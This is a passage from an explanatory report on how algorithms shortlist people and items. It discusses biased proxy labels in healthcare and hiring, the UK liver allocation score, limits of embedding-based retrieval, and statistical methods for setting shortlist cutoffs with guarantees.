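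The comparison may overstate the benefit for the commercial product, which already left out race. The condition is also hard to check. A developer can calculate how a feature relates to the proxy, but needs data on the target to calculate how the feature relates to the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target for a small subset of people, which may be too few to train a model but enough to choose its features. Where that is impossible, as with undetected crime, they recommend testing whether the choice of features changes under a range of assumptions. The usual advice to include every feature remains sound when the proxy differs from the target only by random noise.

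### Testing for the wrong prediction

Psychologists who design a depression questionnaire have to show that it does not simply measure anxiety, which often accompanies depression. They call this property discriminant validity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the idea into a statistical test of whether an algorithm's score predicts the intended outcome better than one it should not predict.

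The evaluator chooses one or more acceptable proxies for the target and one impermissible outcome, such as race. Platt scaling, a standard method, then converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome, using data set aside for this. For every person, the evaluator calculates how far each probability was from what happened. If there is one acceptable proxy, a signed-rank test compares its errors with those for the impermissible outcome. If there are several, the evaluator ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and checks whether the impermissible one ranks lower than it would if the errors were shuffled at random.

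A pass is evidence that the score predicts the acceptable outcomes better, but a fail is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small to show a real difference.

Coston tried the test on a simple model that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether law students would get above-median first-year grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

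The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A score with no information about race or grades could assign everyone a 93% chance of being white and be nearly right for 93% of them. For first-year grades, it could only assign everyone a 50% chance of being above the median, since half the students are. Race would therefore seem easier to predict than first-year grades for 93% of students. The separate scaling, which Coston presents as a safeguard against such differences, cannot make a lopsided outcome as hard to predict as an evenly split one.

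The model was built to predict first-year grades, but it is much better at separating applicants by race. It scores a randomly chosen white applicant above a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time, but scores a randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades above one without them only 63% of the time. This measure is better evidence against the model because the racial mix of the sample does not distort it.

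Coston also tested a version trained to remove information about race. It failed too, but 93% of the sample was white, so it might have failed no matter how well the removal worked.

The second trial used COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. Coston asked whether the score predicted re-arrest within two years better than it predicted being under 25 or being Black. The score clearly failed for age and narrowly failed for race, where the p-value was 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would have shown little about whether the score predicts crime, because re-arrest could be a poor measure of crime.

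For a care-management programme, the most useful version of the test might treat illness as the acceptable outcome and cost as the impermissible one, without considering race. The evaluator could then check directly whether the score follows illness or cost.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's attempt to automate résumé screening combined a doubtful label with strong proxies. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, describes a team that began work in 2014 on software to rate applicants from one to five stars. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) adds that the models learned from résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. The models in effect scored applicants by their resemblance to earlier ones, much like the British medical school's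 program that learned from its selectors' past decisions.

The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs ignore those terms, but this dealt only with the proxies for gender that someone had noticed. According to an extract from the Reuters report on the blog Super Punch, the software also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to ban. Goodman argues in an American Civil Liberties Union article, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, that looking for résumés like the old ones is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

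Amazon had abandoned the project by early 2017. People often cite it as a tool that rejected women, but Reuters called it experimental, and the reports do not show how many real applicants it affected. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped it. According to the version of the report in Arab News, the technology returned results "almost at random", so it may have been bad at finding good engineers of either sex.

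### Five years of benefit from a liver

The British scheme for allocating donated livers is a harder case, because its designers chose their measure deliberately and tried to get closer to the target than a measure of need would. Since 2018, a Transplant Benefit Score has ranked adults on the main waiting list whenever a suitable liver becomes available from a donor who died after brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant, the authority that runs the scheme, defines the score as a difference:

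benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

A measure that counts only the first five years of survival ignores any later benefit. In an invented example, a young patient would live 4 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while an older patient would live 2 without and 4 with. The older patient ranks higher because the transplant adds 2 years rather than 0.8. But if the young patient would gain another 25 years after that and the older one another 6, the young patient would benefit more over a lifetime. A cap of this kind hides more of the benefit for people who have longer left to live.

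*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the score had redirected livers from younger to older patients. Death rates became equal across ages, and fewer people died after a short time on the list. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission from patient groups, argues that the five-year cap underestimates the benefit to younger people and that enough data now exist to give more weight to later years. It also questions the weight given to age, quoting a criticism that the score can put older patients who are not ill enough to qualify for the list ahead of many younger patients with severe disease.

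The nearest thing to a reply from the authority is *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), which Allen, Taylor and colleagues wrote with members of its Liver Advisory Group. They report that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not suffer, as the scheme intended. They add that the authority is investigating signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage. The authority updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. The five-year cap was still in place when the patient groups objected in September 2025.

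The two sides partly disagree about the target. The score suits the aim of preventing deaths in the next few years, and the shift towards older patients follows from that aim. If the aim is instead to add as many years of life as possible, the cap introduces a label bias against the young. Better statistics could improve the estimates for either aim but could not determine which aim to pursue. The complaint about age is different, because a score that favours someone too well to need a transplant over someone severely ill looks wrong under either aim.

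### What would justify a proxy

A developer could fairly reply that every usable criterion is a proxy. Nobody can observe future job performance or illness when the list is made, and a recruiter who reads every résumé relies on proxies too. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice. The programme existed partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and the rest of the industry used cost as its measure too.

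Counting chronic conditions instead of costs is also imperfect, because hospitals record a condition only after someone diagnoses it. Patients who see doctors less often will have fewer conditions on file, so the count may carry some of the same bias as cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced this worry by checking blood pressure and laboratory results, although these also exist only for patients who have been tested.

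This defence works against anyone who demands a perfect measure, but it does not show that all proxies are equally good. The care-management models all used imperfect labels, yet the share of Black patients among those they selected ranged from 14% to 27%. Shortlisting also makes a proxy's errors matter more, because the top scorers tend to be candidates whom the proxy overrates.

The most direct way to test a proxy is to compare it with a better measure of the target in a sample of candidates. The evaluator checks whether people with equal scores are equally ill, or equally good at the job, regardless of their group. This comparison revealed the problem with using cost as the label, after years of checks against cost had found nothing wrong. The comparison is harder in hiring because supervisors' ratings may be biased and the employer has no performance data for the people it rejected.

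Comparing the shortlists that two defensible proxies produce takes less work. If the proxies select nearly the same people, the choice between them matters little. Otherwise, the decision-maker should be able to explain why the chosen proxy is closer to the target.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients care management would help most. The programmes assume that the sickest patients will gain the most from extra help, but some may be too ill for it to make a difference. The liver score is at least designed to estimate what treatment would change. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that evaluators should measure the results of using a prediction as well as its accuracy. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation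 rates by seven percentage points. A non-randomised study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no benefit. Randomised trials are slow and expensive, but they provide the most important evidence for programmes meant to improve people's lives because they test the proxy together with the help that follows it.

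## How large pools are searched and ranked

The care-management software could score every patient because each score took very little computing. Having a language model read every file is much slower and more expensive. Huotala and colleagues found a price of about $12 for roughly 1,440 abstracts, and at that rate a million abstracts would cost more than $8,000. A laboratory might pay that once for an important review, but a recruitment site could hardly afford it for every vacancy. Large systems therefore work in stages, using a fast, rough method to search the whole pool and slower methods to examine what is left.

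Suppose a recruiter wants a shortlist of twenty hospital pharmacists from a database of a million résumés. A current system might proceed like this:

1. Before anyone searches, a model turns each résumé into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 numbers, and the system stores it. Engineers call this vector an embedding.
2. The recruiter describes the person she wants. A model turns her description, the query, into a vector of the same length, and the system retrieves the 1,000 résumés with the most similar vectors.
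3. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and one résumé together, rescores the 1,000 and keeps the best 100.
4. A language model compares the 100 finalists and picks twenty.

Developers train the embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, until matching texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get different ones. Retrieval therefore also uses criteria learned from examples, and those examples may have nothing to do with hiring. Retrieval is fast because the system processes the résumés in advance, but that processing can't be tailored to the recruiter's query. The reranker can pick out the details that matter to her, but it has to run again for every résumé and every query.

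Some systems skip the last step, and others do it in different ways. The language model can score each finalist separately, which takes 100 readings and may leave many candidates tied. It can compare them in pairs, which takes 4,950 comparisons if it covers every pair. Or it can rank the whole list in one prompt, although the order of the names may affect the result. The format can also shift the weight the model gives to each criterion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found with Gemini.

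### Measuring similarity

Most systems measure similarity by the angle between two vectors. For a query *q* and a candidate *d*, the cosine similarity is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here |*q*| is the length of the vector *q*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

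Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the query was (3, 4), which has length 5. The four candidates below also have length 5.

| Candidate | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / 25 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 5) | (0 + 20) / 25 | 0.80 |
| C | (5, 0) | (15 + 0) / 25 | 0.60 |
| D | (−4, 3) | (−12 + 12) / 25 | 0 |

A search for the top two returns A and B. In a real embedding, a single number rarely corresponds to a recognizable trait, such as years of experience, so a recruiter cannot tell from the vector why someone ranked low.

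### The first stage sets a ceiling

Suppose 25 people in the database are qualified. Retrieval includes 20 of them (80%) in its 1,000 candidates, and the reranker keeps 18 of those 20 (90%). Recall is now 18 out of 25, or 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and even a faultless language model cannot recover the other seven. A perfect reranker would have raised recall to 80%, and any further improvement has to come from retrieval.

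Retrieving 5,000 résumés instead of 1,000 recovers the missing people only if they rank between 1,001st and 5,000th, and reranking then takes five times as much computation.

Qualified candidates may rank much lower in a bigger pool. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, which researchers call drowning, in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* and found that the scores of irrelevant documents for a given query roughly follow a bell curve. If a qualified candidate scores four standard deviations above the average unqualified one, about one unqualified candidate in 32,000 will beat her by chance. In a pool of 1,000 there will probably be none, but in a pool of a million there will be about 32, enough to push her out of the top twenty. When the researchers added a million web passages to a small scientific collection, recall in the top ten fell by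 roughly 20%.

### Combinations that no query can return

In the example above, no query can make B and C the top two. The vectors lie around the circle in the order C, A, B, D, and the two nearest to any query are always neighbours. B and C are not neighbours, and neither are A and D, so only four of the six pairs can be the top two. With 46 candidates on a circle, only 46 of the 1,035 pairs could be. More pairs become possible when each vector has more numbers. With three numbers each, the four candidates could be arranged so that any pair could come top.

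*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, August 2025) argues that every fixed vector length has a limit of this kind. The claim is about satisfying many combinations at once. A developer could move the vectors to make B and C neighbours, but then another pair could no longer be neighbours.

The argument starts with a table that has a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 for a relevant document and −1 for an irrelevant one. Vectors of *d* numbers can only produce score tables of rank *d* or less, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* rows. The sign rank of a pattern of +1s and −1s is the lowest rank of any table whose entries have the same signs. The vectors' length must be at least the sign rank minus one. Some patterns have arbitrarily high sign rank, so no fixed length can handle them all.

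Archish S and colleagues replied that short lists do not need long vectors. Using a 2016 result by Alon and colleagues, they argued that if no query has more than *k* right answers, vectors of 2*k* + 1 numbers are enough for any number of documents. For pairs, five numbers are enough because the documents can be numbered and document *j* given the vector (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴). For any two documents, some fourth-degree polynomial is positive at their numbers and negative at all the others. If the query vector consists of that polynomial's five coefficients, each document's score has the same sign as the polynomial's value at its number, so the right two rank first.

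The trick needs almost unlimited precision. For 50,000 documents, an analysis in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that such vectors separate right answers from wrong ones by only about 10⁻²⁰, which is far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic. A later version of the paper by Weller and colleagues therefore requires a margin *m*. Relevant documents must score at least *m* above a threshold, and the rest at least *m* below it. Each combination then needs its own query vector some distance from the others, and only so many fit on a sphere. To make every set of *k* documents out of *n* retrievable, the vectors need

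*d* ≥ log(number of possible sets) / log(1 + 1/*m*)

For lists of twenty from a million résumés and a margin of 0.1, which is close to the largest possible, the formula gives a minimum vector length of 98 numbers. Current models use ten to forty times as many. The length actually needed may be greater than this minimum, but Bangachev and colleagues proved that the length needed for the best margin grows in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*). Enlarging the pool from a million to a billion would therefore increase the required length by about two-thirds. They do not give the constant needed to calculate a recommended length, but the growth is slow enough that vector length is unlikely to explain most failures in practice.

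Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They adjusted the vectors directly, without using any text, to make every pair of documents retrievable, using the correct answers as a guide. For each of several small vector lengths, they added documents until this failed. Extending the resulting curve far beyond the data suggested limits of about 4 million documents for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096. These estimates also depend on the training method, since Bangachev and colleagues succeeded with much shorter vectors when they used a different training objective.

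### The LIMIT test

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each naming a person and just under 50 things that person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has two right answers, all drawn from the same 46 people, because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair.

The leading embedding models the researchers tested, from Google, Qwen, Snowflake and others, struggled to find even 20% of the right answers in their top 100. They then removed everyone except the 46. The table shows the results for one embedding model and two alternatives. BM25 is a long-established keyword method that scores documents by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which stores a vector for each word or piece of a word.

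| Method, with 46 documents | Recall in top 2 | Recall in top 10 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4% | 22% | 43% |
| E5-Mistral, one vector of 4,096 numbers | 29.5% | 68.1% | 85.2% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| BM25 | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

No embedding model reached 60% recall in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, answered every query correctly. A good final stage could therefore solve the task easily, but in the full version it would seldom receive the right documents.

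The keyword method, BM25, did well partly because the queries and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen model's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models.

LIMIT is also an unusual test. It scores 28.5 on a measure of how much queries share their right answers, while four ordinary datasets score 0.6 or less. A résumé database may be closer to LIMIT than those datasets are, since almost any two people have something in common that an employer might ask for.

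Weller and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory covers only models that use one vector per document. It does not cover users who would accept a few mistakes, as most recruiters would. It shows that some combinations must fail but cannot predict which kinds will, so a particular search may work perfectly.

### Why the models fail

Vector length cannot explain the models' failures on the 46 documents. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, 12 numbers per vector were enough, yet models that use thousands of numbers per vector failed. The researchers accept that the models must have other weaknesses.

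Part of the failure arises because the models had never seen documents like these. Weller and colleagues ruled this explanation out after they trained a model on similar questions about other items and recall in the top ten rose from almost zero to only 2.8%. But when Archish S and colleagues trained a different model on some of LIMIT's own queries and tested it on the rest, recall in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%. Recall in the top two still reached only 12%, compared with 4% for choosing two of the 46 people at random. The training also damaged the model's ordinary web search, where recall in the top 100 fell from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model learned the task perfectly and lost about one percentage point on web search.

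Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence about the cause in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and used the known answers to search for the best query vector. The vectors they found this way retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of the 20 datasets. The vectors that models produced from the words of the query rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

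The 95% is a generous upper limit. If a query has one right answer, using that document's own vector as the query will usually find it, so a high score is almost automatic. The test shows that the stored vectors seldom rule out the right answer, but not whether any model could work out the right query vector from the words alone. Wikum and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, a small network could do so perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would take exponentially long to find that network. On a benchmark of questions that need reasoning, their trained models found 96% to 98% of the right documents for queries they had trained on, but only 15% to 25% for new queries, which are the kind recruiters mostly write.

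A single vector also has to summarise everything in a document. *SkillRep* (2026), a paper on finding instruction files for AI agents, tested adding irrelevant sections to the documents that should have been retrieved. This worsened retrieval with one vector per document, but not with one vector per section. For the same reason, a pharmacist with a long and varied career might rank below an equally good one whose résumé covers only pharmacy.

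### Combining search methods

Multi-vector search avoids much of this but needs more storage. A résumé split into 500 word pieces, each represented by 128 numbers, takes up about sixty times as much space as a single vector of 1,024 numbers. *NeoMME* (2026) describes ways to compress the vectors and discard unlikely candidates early. It also states that results on artificial benchmarks such as LIMIT do not prove that multi-vector search is better at every task.

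Keyword search takes less computation than embedding search. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that in BEIR, a 2021 comparison of ten retrieval methods on 18 datasets, embedding models beat keyword search on material similar to their training data but consistently did worse than BM25, a standard keyword method, on unfamiliar material. Embedding models have improved since then, but the two methods still tend to miss different things. VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* reports that Weller and colleagues recommend using both. If embedding search finds 80% of the qualified candidates and keyword search finds 60%, passing on everyone found by either method keeps 92% of the qualified candidates if the misses are independent, and at least 80% if they are not.

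### "And", "or" and "not"

Employers often join their criteria with words such as "or", which a single query vector handles badly. Suppose an employer searches for "hospital pharmacists or veterinary nurses", and the pool contains one of each. A vector that blends the two descriptions points somewhere between those two candidates. If a third candidate's vector lies there, that candidate ranks above at least one of them despite being neither a hospital pharmacist nor a veterinary nurse.

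Ordinary embedding models give little weight to the words that connect search terms. *LogiCoL* (2025) compared pairs of queries for Wikipedia entries, where both queries used the same terms and only the logic differed. The two queries in a pair had no right answers in common, yet their similarity scores were highly correlated, at 0.88 for one pair of query types and 0.64 for another. A recruiter who asks for pharmacists without hospital experience may therefore get much the same list as one who asks for pharmacists with it.

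In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval models on queries that combine "and" with "or", using a benchmark called ANDOR. A typical query asks for clothing that is black or brown, and denim or satin, and so on through seven to nine categories. Each query has two right answers among 50,000 products, and many of the wrong products fail in only one category. Without special training, the multi-vector model GTE-ModernColBERT found 81% more of the right products in its top two than the best single-vector model. After training, it found about twice as many as the two single-vector models trained the same way. In the fairest comparison, which used a model that can produce either kind of embedding, the multi-vector version also found about twice as many as the single-vector version.

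A multi-vector model takes each vector in the query, finds its best match among the candidate's vectors, and averages the results:

score = average over query vectors of (highest similarity to any candidate vector)

Taking the highest similarity works like "or", since one good match is enough. Taking the average works only loosely like "and". If each condition had one vector, a candidate who met eight of nine conditions perfectly and scored zero on the ninth would lose only a ninth of the score. A weighted sum has the same weakness, because high scores on some criteria can offset a zero on another.

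Agarwal and colleagues also proved that for some queries of this form, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of a multi-vector embedding grows much more slowly. The proof is little help in estimating practical sizes, because its construction would need about 772 million vectors per candidate for just two conditions. The benchmark results are better evidence for choosing a system.

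A system can also search for each condition separately and apply the logic afterwards. For example, it might take the lower score for "and", the higher for "or", and one minus the score for "not". A candidate who scores 0.9 for pharmacy and 0.1 for speaking Polish would get 0.1 for a post that requires both. *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning* (2025) tested this idea on artificial queries with every logical combination of three terms. The method outperformed embedding the whole query, most of all when the query contained "not", and its advantage grew with the number of terms, especially with "and".

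The system has to apply the logic to the whole pool, because applying it only to the 1,000 résumés that a blended query retrieved could not recover the people that query missed. This is practical because each extra condition adds only one similarity calculation per résumé. For an absolute requirement such as a pharmacist's licence, a filter on a reliable database field is safer, because similarity scores can put an unlicensed applicant with a very similar résumé near the top.

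## Where to draw the line, and what can be guaranteed

Once a system has ranked the pool, someone has to decide where the list stops. A similarity of 0.8 between a query and a résumé does not mean the applicant has an 80% chance of being qualified, so a recruiter who sets the cutoff at 0.8, or at the top 150 names, cannot tell how many qualified applicants she will include or miss. Statisticians have found several ways to attach a guarantee to a cutoff, but each limits a different error, and limiting one often increases another.

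### Calibrated scores

Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies. Of the candidates who score 0.4, 40% are qualified, and the same holds for every other score *a* that the system gives:

Pr(qualified | score = *a*) = *a*

Suppose the pool of 1,000 applicants has calibrated scores at three levels.

| Score | Applicants | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 60 |
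| 0.05 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A system that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.14 would be calibrated too, since 14% of them are qualified. But an employer who wanted 80 qualified people would have to list about 571 applicants at random. If the system scored the top 200 at 0.5 and the rest lower, the employer would need 160 names. With the three levels in the table, 150 are enough. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, dividing applicants into finer groups never makes the necessary list longer on average, provided the score stays calibrated.

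### Enough qualified candidates

To find the cutoff for a target of 80, the employer starts at the top and adds up the scores. The 50 applicants who scored 0.8 contribute 40 expected qualified people. All 150 who scored 0.4 would add 60, which is more than necessary, so the employer takes only a share of them:

share = (target − expected qualified above the cutoff score) / (expected qualified at the cutoff score) = (80 − 40) / 60 = 2/3

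The list therefore contains all 50 applicants in the top group and 100 chosen at random from the next 150, who all have a score of 0.4. The random draw excludes the other 50. No rule that uses only these scores can produce a shorter list that contains 80 qualified people on average.

This guarantee holds only on average over many pools, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Wang and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose applicants with a certain diploma are always qualified, applicants without it have an 8% chance, and everyone gets the same score because it ignores the diploma. To expect 80 qualified people on the list, the employer should list 80 people from a pool of 1,000 diploma holders, but all 1,000 from a pool with none. The scores are the same in both pools, so the list will have the same expected length in both. A list of 540 names would be 460 too long for the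 first pool and 460 too short for the second, and any other length would be further off in one of them.

Real pools are never that extreme, but news of a vacancy spreading by word of mouth at one college could produce a milder version. The employer could avoid the problem if it knew each applicant's true probability of being qualified given everything on file. But in general, no amount of data can reveal those probabilities without assumptions about how the data arise.

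Real scores are also seldom perfectly calibrated. Calibrated Subset Selection, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, accepts any score and uses past candidates with known outcomes to choose the cutoff. For each possible cutoff, it calculates the share of past candidates who were both qualified and above it. It then picks the highest cutoff at which this share is at least

*k*/*m* + √( ln(2/*α*) / 2*n* )

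Here *k* is the number of qualified people wanted, *m* is the size of the pool, *n* is the number of past candidates, and *α* is the accepted risk that those past candidates are misleading. The second term is a safety margin that must be large enough to cover every possible cutoff at once.

The margin makes the list much longer when data are scarce. The next table applies the formula to the pool of 1,000, with a target of 80 and a 10% risk, assuming that past candidates resemble the present ones. Ties are broken at random.

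| Past candidates | Qualified people the method aims for | Length of list |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 80 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 181 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 574 |
| 100 | 202 | No list is long enough |

With 100 past candidates, the method's target would exceed the number of qualified people in the pool. With fewer than about 420, even shortlisting everyone would not satisfy the formula. A large employer might have that many past candidates for a common job, but few employers have that many for a specialist post.

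Wang and colleagues tested Calibrated Subset Selection on US census records of about 2.2 million people, counting employed people as qualified. They adjusted the data so that about 20% were qualified, drew pools of 100 and set a target of five qualified people per list on average. The method met the target in more than 90% of runs, as guaranteed. When they made the scores less accurate, the lists grew longer but still contained enough qualified people. A simpler method with a similar guarantee, which sorts past candidates into bins of equal size, also met the target but usually needed longer lists. Three common approaches without a guarantee missed the target. One used the raw scores as probabilities, and the other two corrected them in standard ways.

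The failures may be less serious than they sound, because the test counted even a small shortfall as a failure. A method that aims for exactly five, with no safety margin, can be expected to fall slightly short about half the time. The guarantee is weaker than an employer might assume, because it covers only the average across lists. If lists from pools of 100 average five qualified people, about 44% will contain four or fewer. Wang and colleagues also give a formula for single lists. For the target of 80, with a 10% risk from the past data and a further 5% from chance in the pool, it guarantees only 57 qualified people.

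An average can also hide differences between groups. As the researchers made the scores less accurate for a minority group only, the ordinary method shortlisted fewer of its members. A variant that sets a separate target and cutoff for each group kept enough qualified people from both. It does this by shortlisting more people from the group with less reliable scores, which gives the employer more files to read and a reason to collect better data.

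### Few wrong picks

A laboratory that can test only 50 molecules may care more about wasting tests than about missing good ones. Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès (2022) introduced in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, limits the false discovery rate, the average share of the shortlist that is unqualified. With a limit of 20%, at least four out of five picks should be good on average, if an empty list is counted as having no wrong picks.

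The method compares each new candidate with past ones whose outcomes are known. In its simplest form, it gives every new candidate a conformal p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of unqualified past candidates who scored at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Here *n* counts all past candidates, qualified or not. A low p-value means unqualified people rarely score so high. More exactly, the chance that a new candidate is unqualified and has a p-value of *t* or less is at most *t*. Among *m* new candidates, the expected number who meet both conditions is therefore at most *m* × *t*.

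A statistical procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 turns the p-values into a list. It ranks the candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest and calculates *m* × *p* / *rank* for each, where *m* is the number of candidates. The result estimates the largest share of wrong picks if the list stops at that candidate. The procedure then chooses the longest list for which this estimate is within a set limit. Suppose there are five candidates, 99 past candidates and a limit of 20% on wrong picks.

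| Candidate | Unqualified past candidates who scored at least as high | p-value | Estimated wrong picks if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 5 × 0.02 / 1 = 10% |
| B | 8 | 0.09 | 5 × 0.09 / 2 = 22.5% |
| C | 10 | 0.11 | 5 × 0.11 / 3 = 18.3% |
| D | 29 | 0.30 | 5 × 0.30 / 4 = 37.5% |
| E | 54 | 0.55 | 5 × 0.55 / 5 = 55% |

The list is A, B and C. Stopping at B would exceed the limit, but C is nearly as strong as B, and adding it spreads the expected errors over three names instead of two. All five p-values depend on the same 99 past candidates, so these estimates alone do not prove anything. Jin and Candès prove that the average share of wrong picks stays within the limit despite this dependence. The share on any one list can be higher, since one wrong pick out of three is 33%.

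The method also needs plenty of past cases. With 99 of them, no p-value can be lower than 0.01. For a pool of 1,000 applicants and a limit of 10%, the method would therefore list either nobody or at least 100 people.

### Confident predictions that are mostly wrong

Laboratories often use a simpler approach, in which software attaches a confidence level to each prediction and scientists pursue those with high confidence. Jin and Candès show that this can fail badly, using data on 41,127 compounds tested for activity against HIV, about 3% of which were active. For each compound, a model produced a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. Here the set was either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive". At a stated rate of 90%, the sets contained the true answer about 90% of the time, but about 80% of the compounds whose set was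 "active" alone were inactive. At a stated rate of 99%, more than 35% of such compounds were still inactive.

Both figures can be true because a set that contains both answers cannot be wrong. In round numbers, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 compounds, and the sets for 875 of them contain both "active" and "inactive". The sets for the other 125 contain only "active", and 100 of those compounds are inactive. The sets are wrong for 100 of the 1,000 compounds, the permitted 10%, but all the errors are among the 125 that the scientists will choose to test.

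One crude fix is to divide the permitted error by the number of compounds, which demands far more confidence in each one. This limits the chance of even one wrong pick but finds far fewer active compounds. Conformal selection directly controls the share of errors on the list. Jin and Candès tested it on about 8,000 of the HIV compounds and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

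| Limit on wrong picks | Wrong picks | Compounds selected | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

The share of wrong picks stayed very close to the limit, but recall was poor. At the strictest limit, the method missed 92% of the active compounds. The model was a small neural network with little training, and a better one might have found more. The guarantee would also hold for a bad model, but its lists would be short or empty.

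One cutoff may not satisfy two demands. In the applicant pool, no cutoff on these scores can both keep wrong picks to at most 20% and find 80 qualified people. Keeping wrong picks to 20% requires a cutoff of 0.8, which gives a list of 50 with about 40 qualified people. Finding 80 requires the list of 150, of whom 47% are unqualified. A limit of 10% on wrong picks would usually leave the list empty, because even the top group is 20% unqualified. When only a small share of past candidates were qualified, Jin and Candès suggest setting the limit moderately above that share.

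### Few good candidates among the rejected

Jin and Candès point out that the method also works in reverse. The software looks for unqualified candidates to reject, and the limit then applies to the share of rejected candidates who were qualified (the false omission rate). They suggest this for employers who want to avoid screening out good applicants, and for hospitals that use software to set aside low-risk patients so that doctors can concentrate on the rest.

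A shortlist can have a low false omission rate and still leave out many qualified people. Rejecting all 800 applicants who scored 0.05 gives a rate of 5% but loses 40 of the 140 qualified people, or 29%. If the employer sets the limit at 2%, the software can hardly reject anyone, because it has no group in which fewer than 5% are qualified. An employer who mainly wants high recall should therefore set a target for the number of qualified people on the list, as in Calibrated Subset Selection.

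### The true answer among the options

Sometimes the pool is the set of possible answers to one question, such as the diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms. Only one answer is right, and the aim is to show the doctor a short list that contains it. Prediction sets are lists built to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases.

Suppose a hospital wants its lists to contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It has a model that gives every possible diagnosis a probability, and records of 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. The construction has three steps:

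1. For each past patient, the software notes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers from highest to lowest and finds the 90th. Suppose this is 0.15, so the model gave the true diagnosis at least 0.15 in 90 of the 99 cases.
3. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives the new patient 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.25 for bronchitis, 0.16 for heart failure and 0.04 for a blood clot in the lung, the list contains the first three. The list might have only one diagnosis in a clearer case and more than three in a more puzzling one. In general, for a sample size of *n* and a permitted error rate of *α*, the position in step 2 is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

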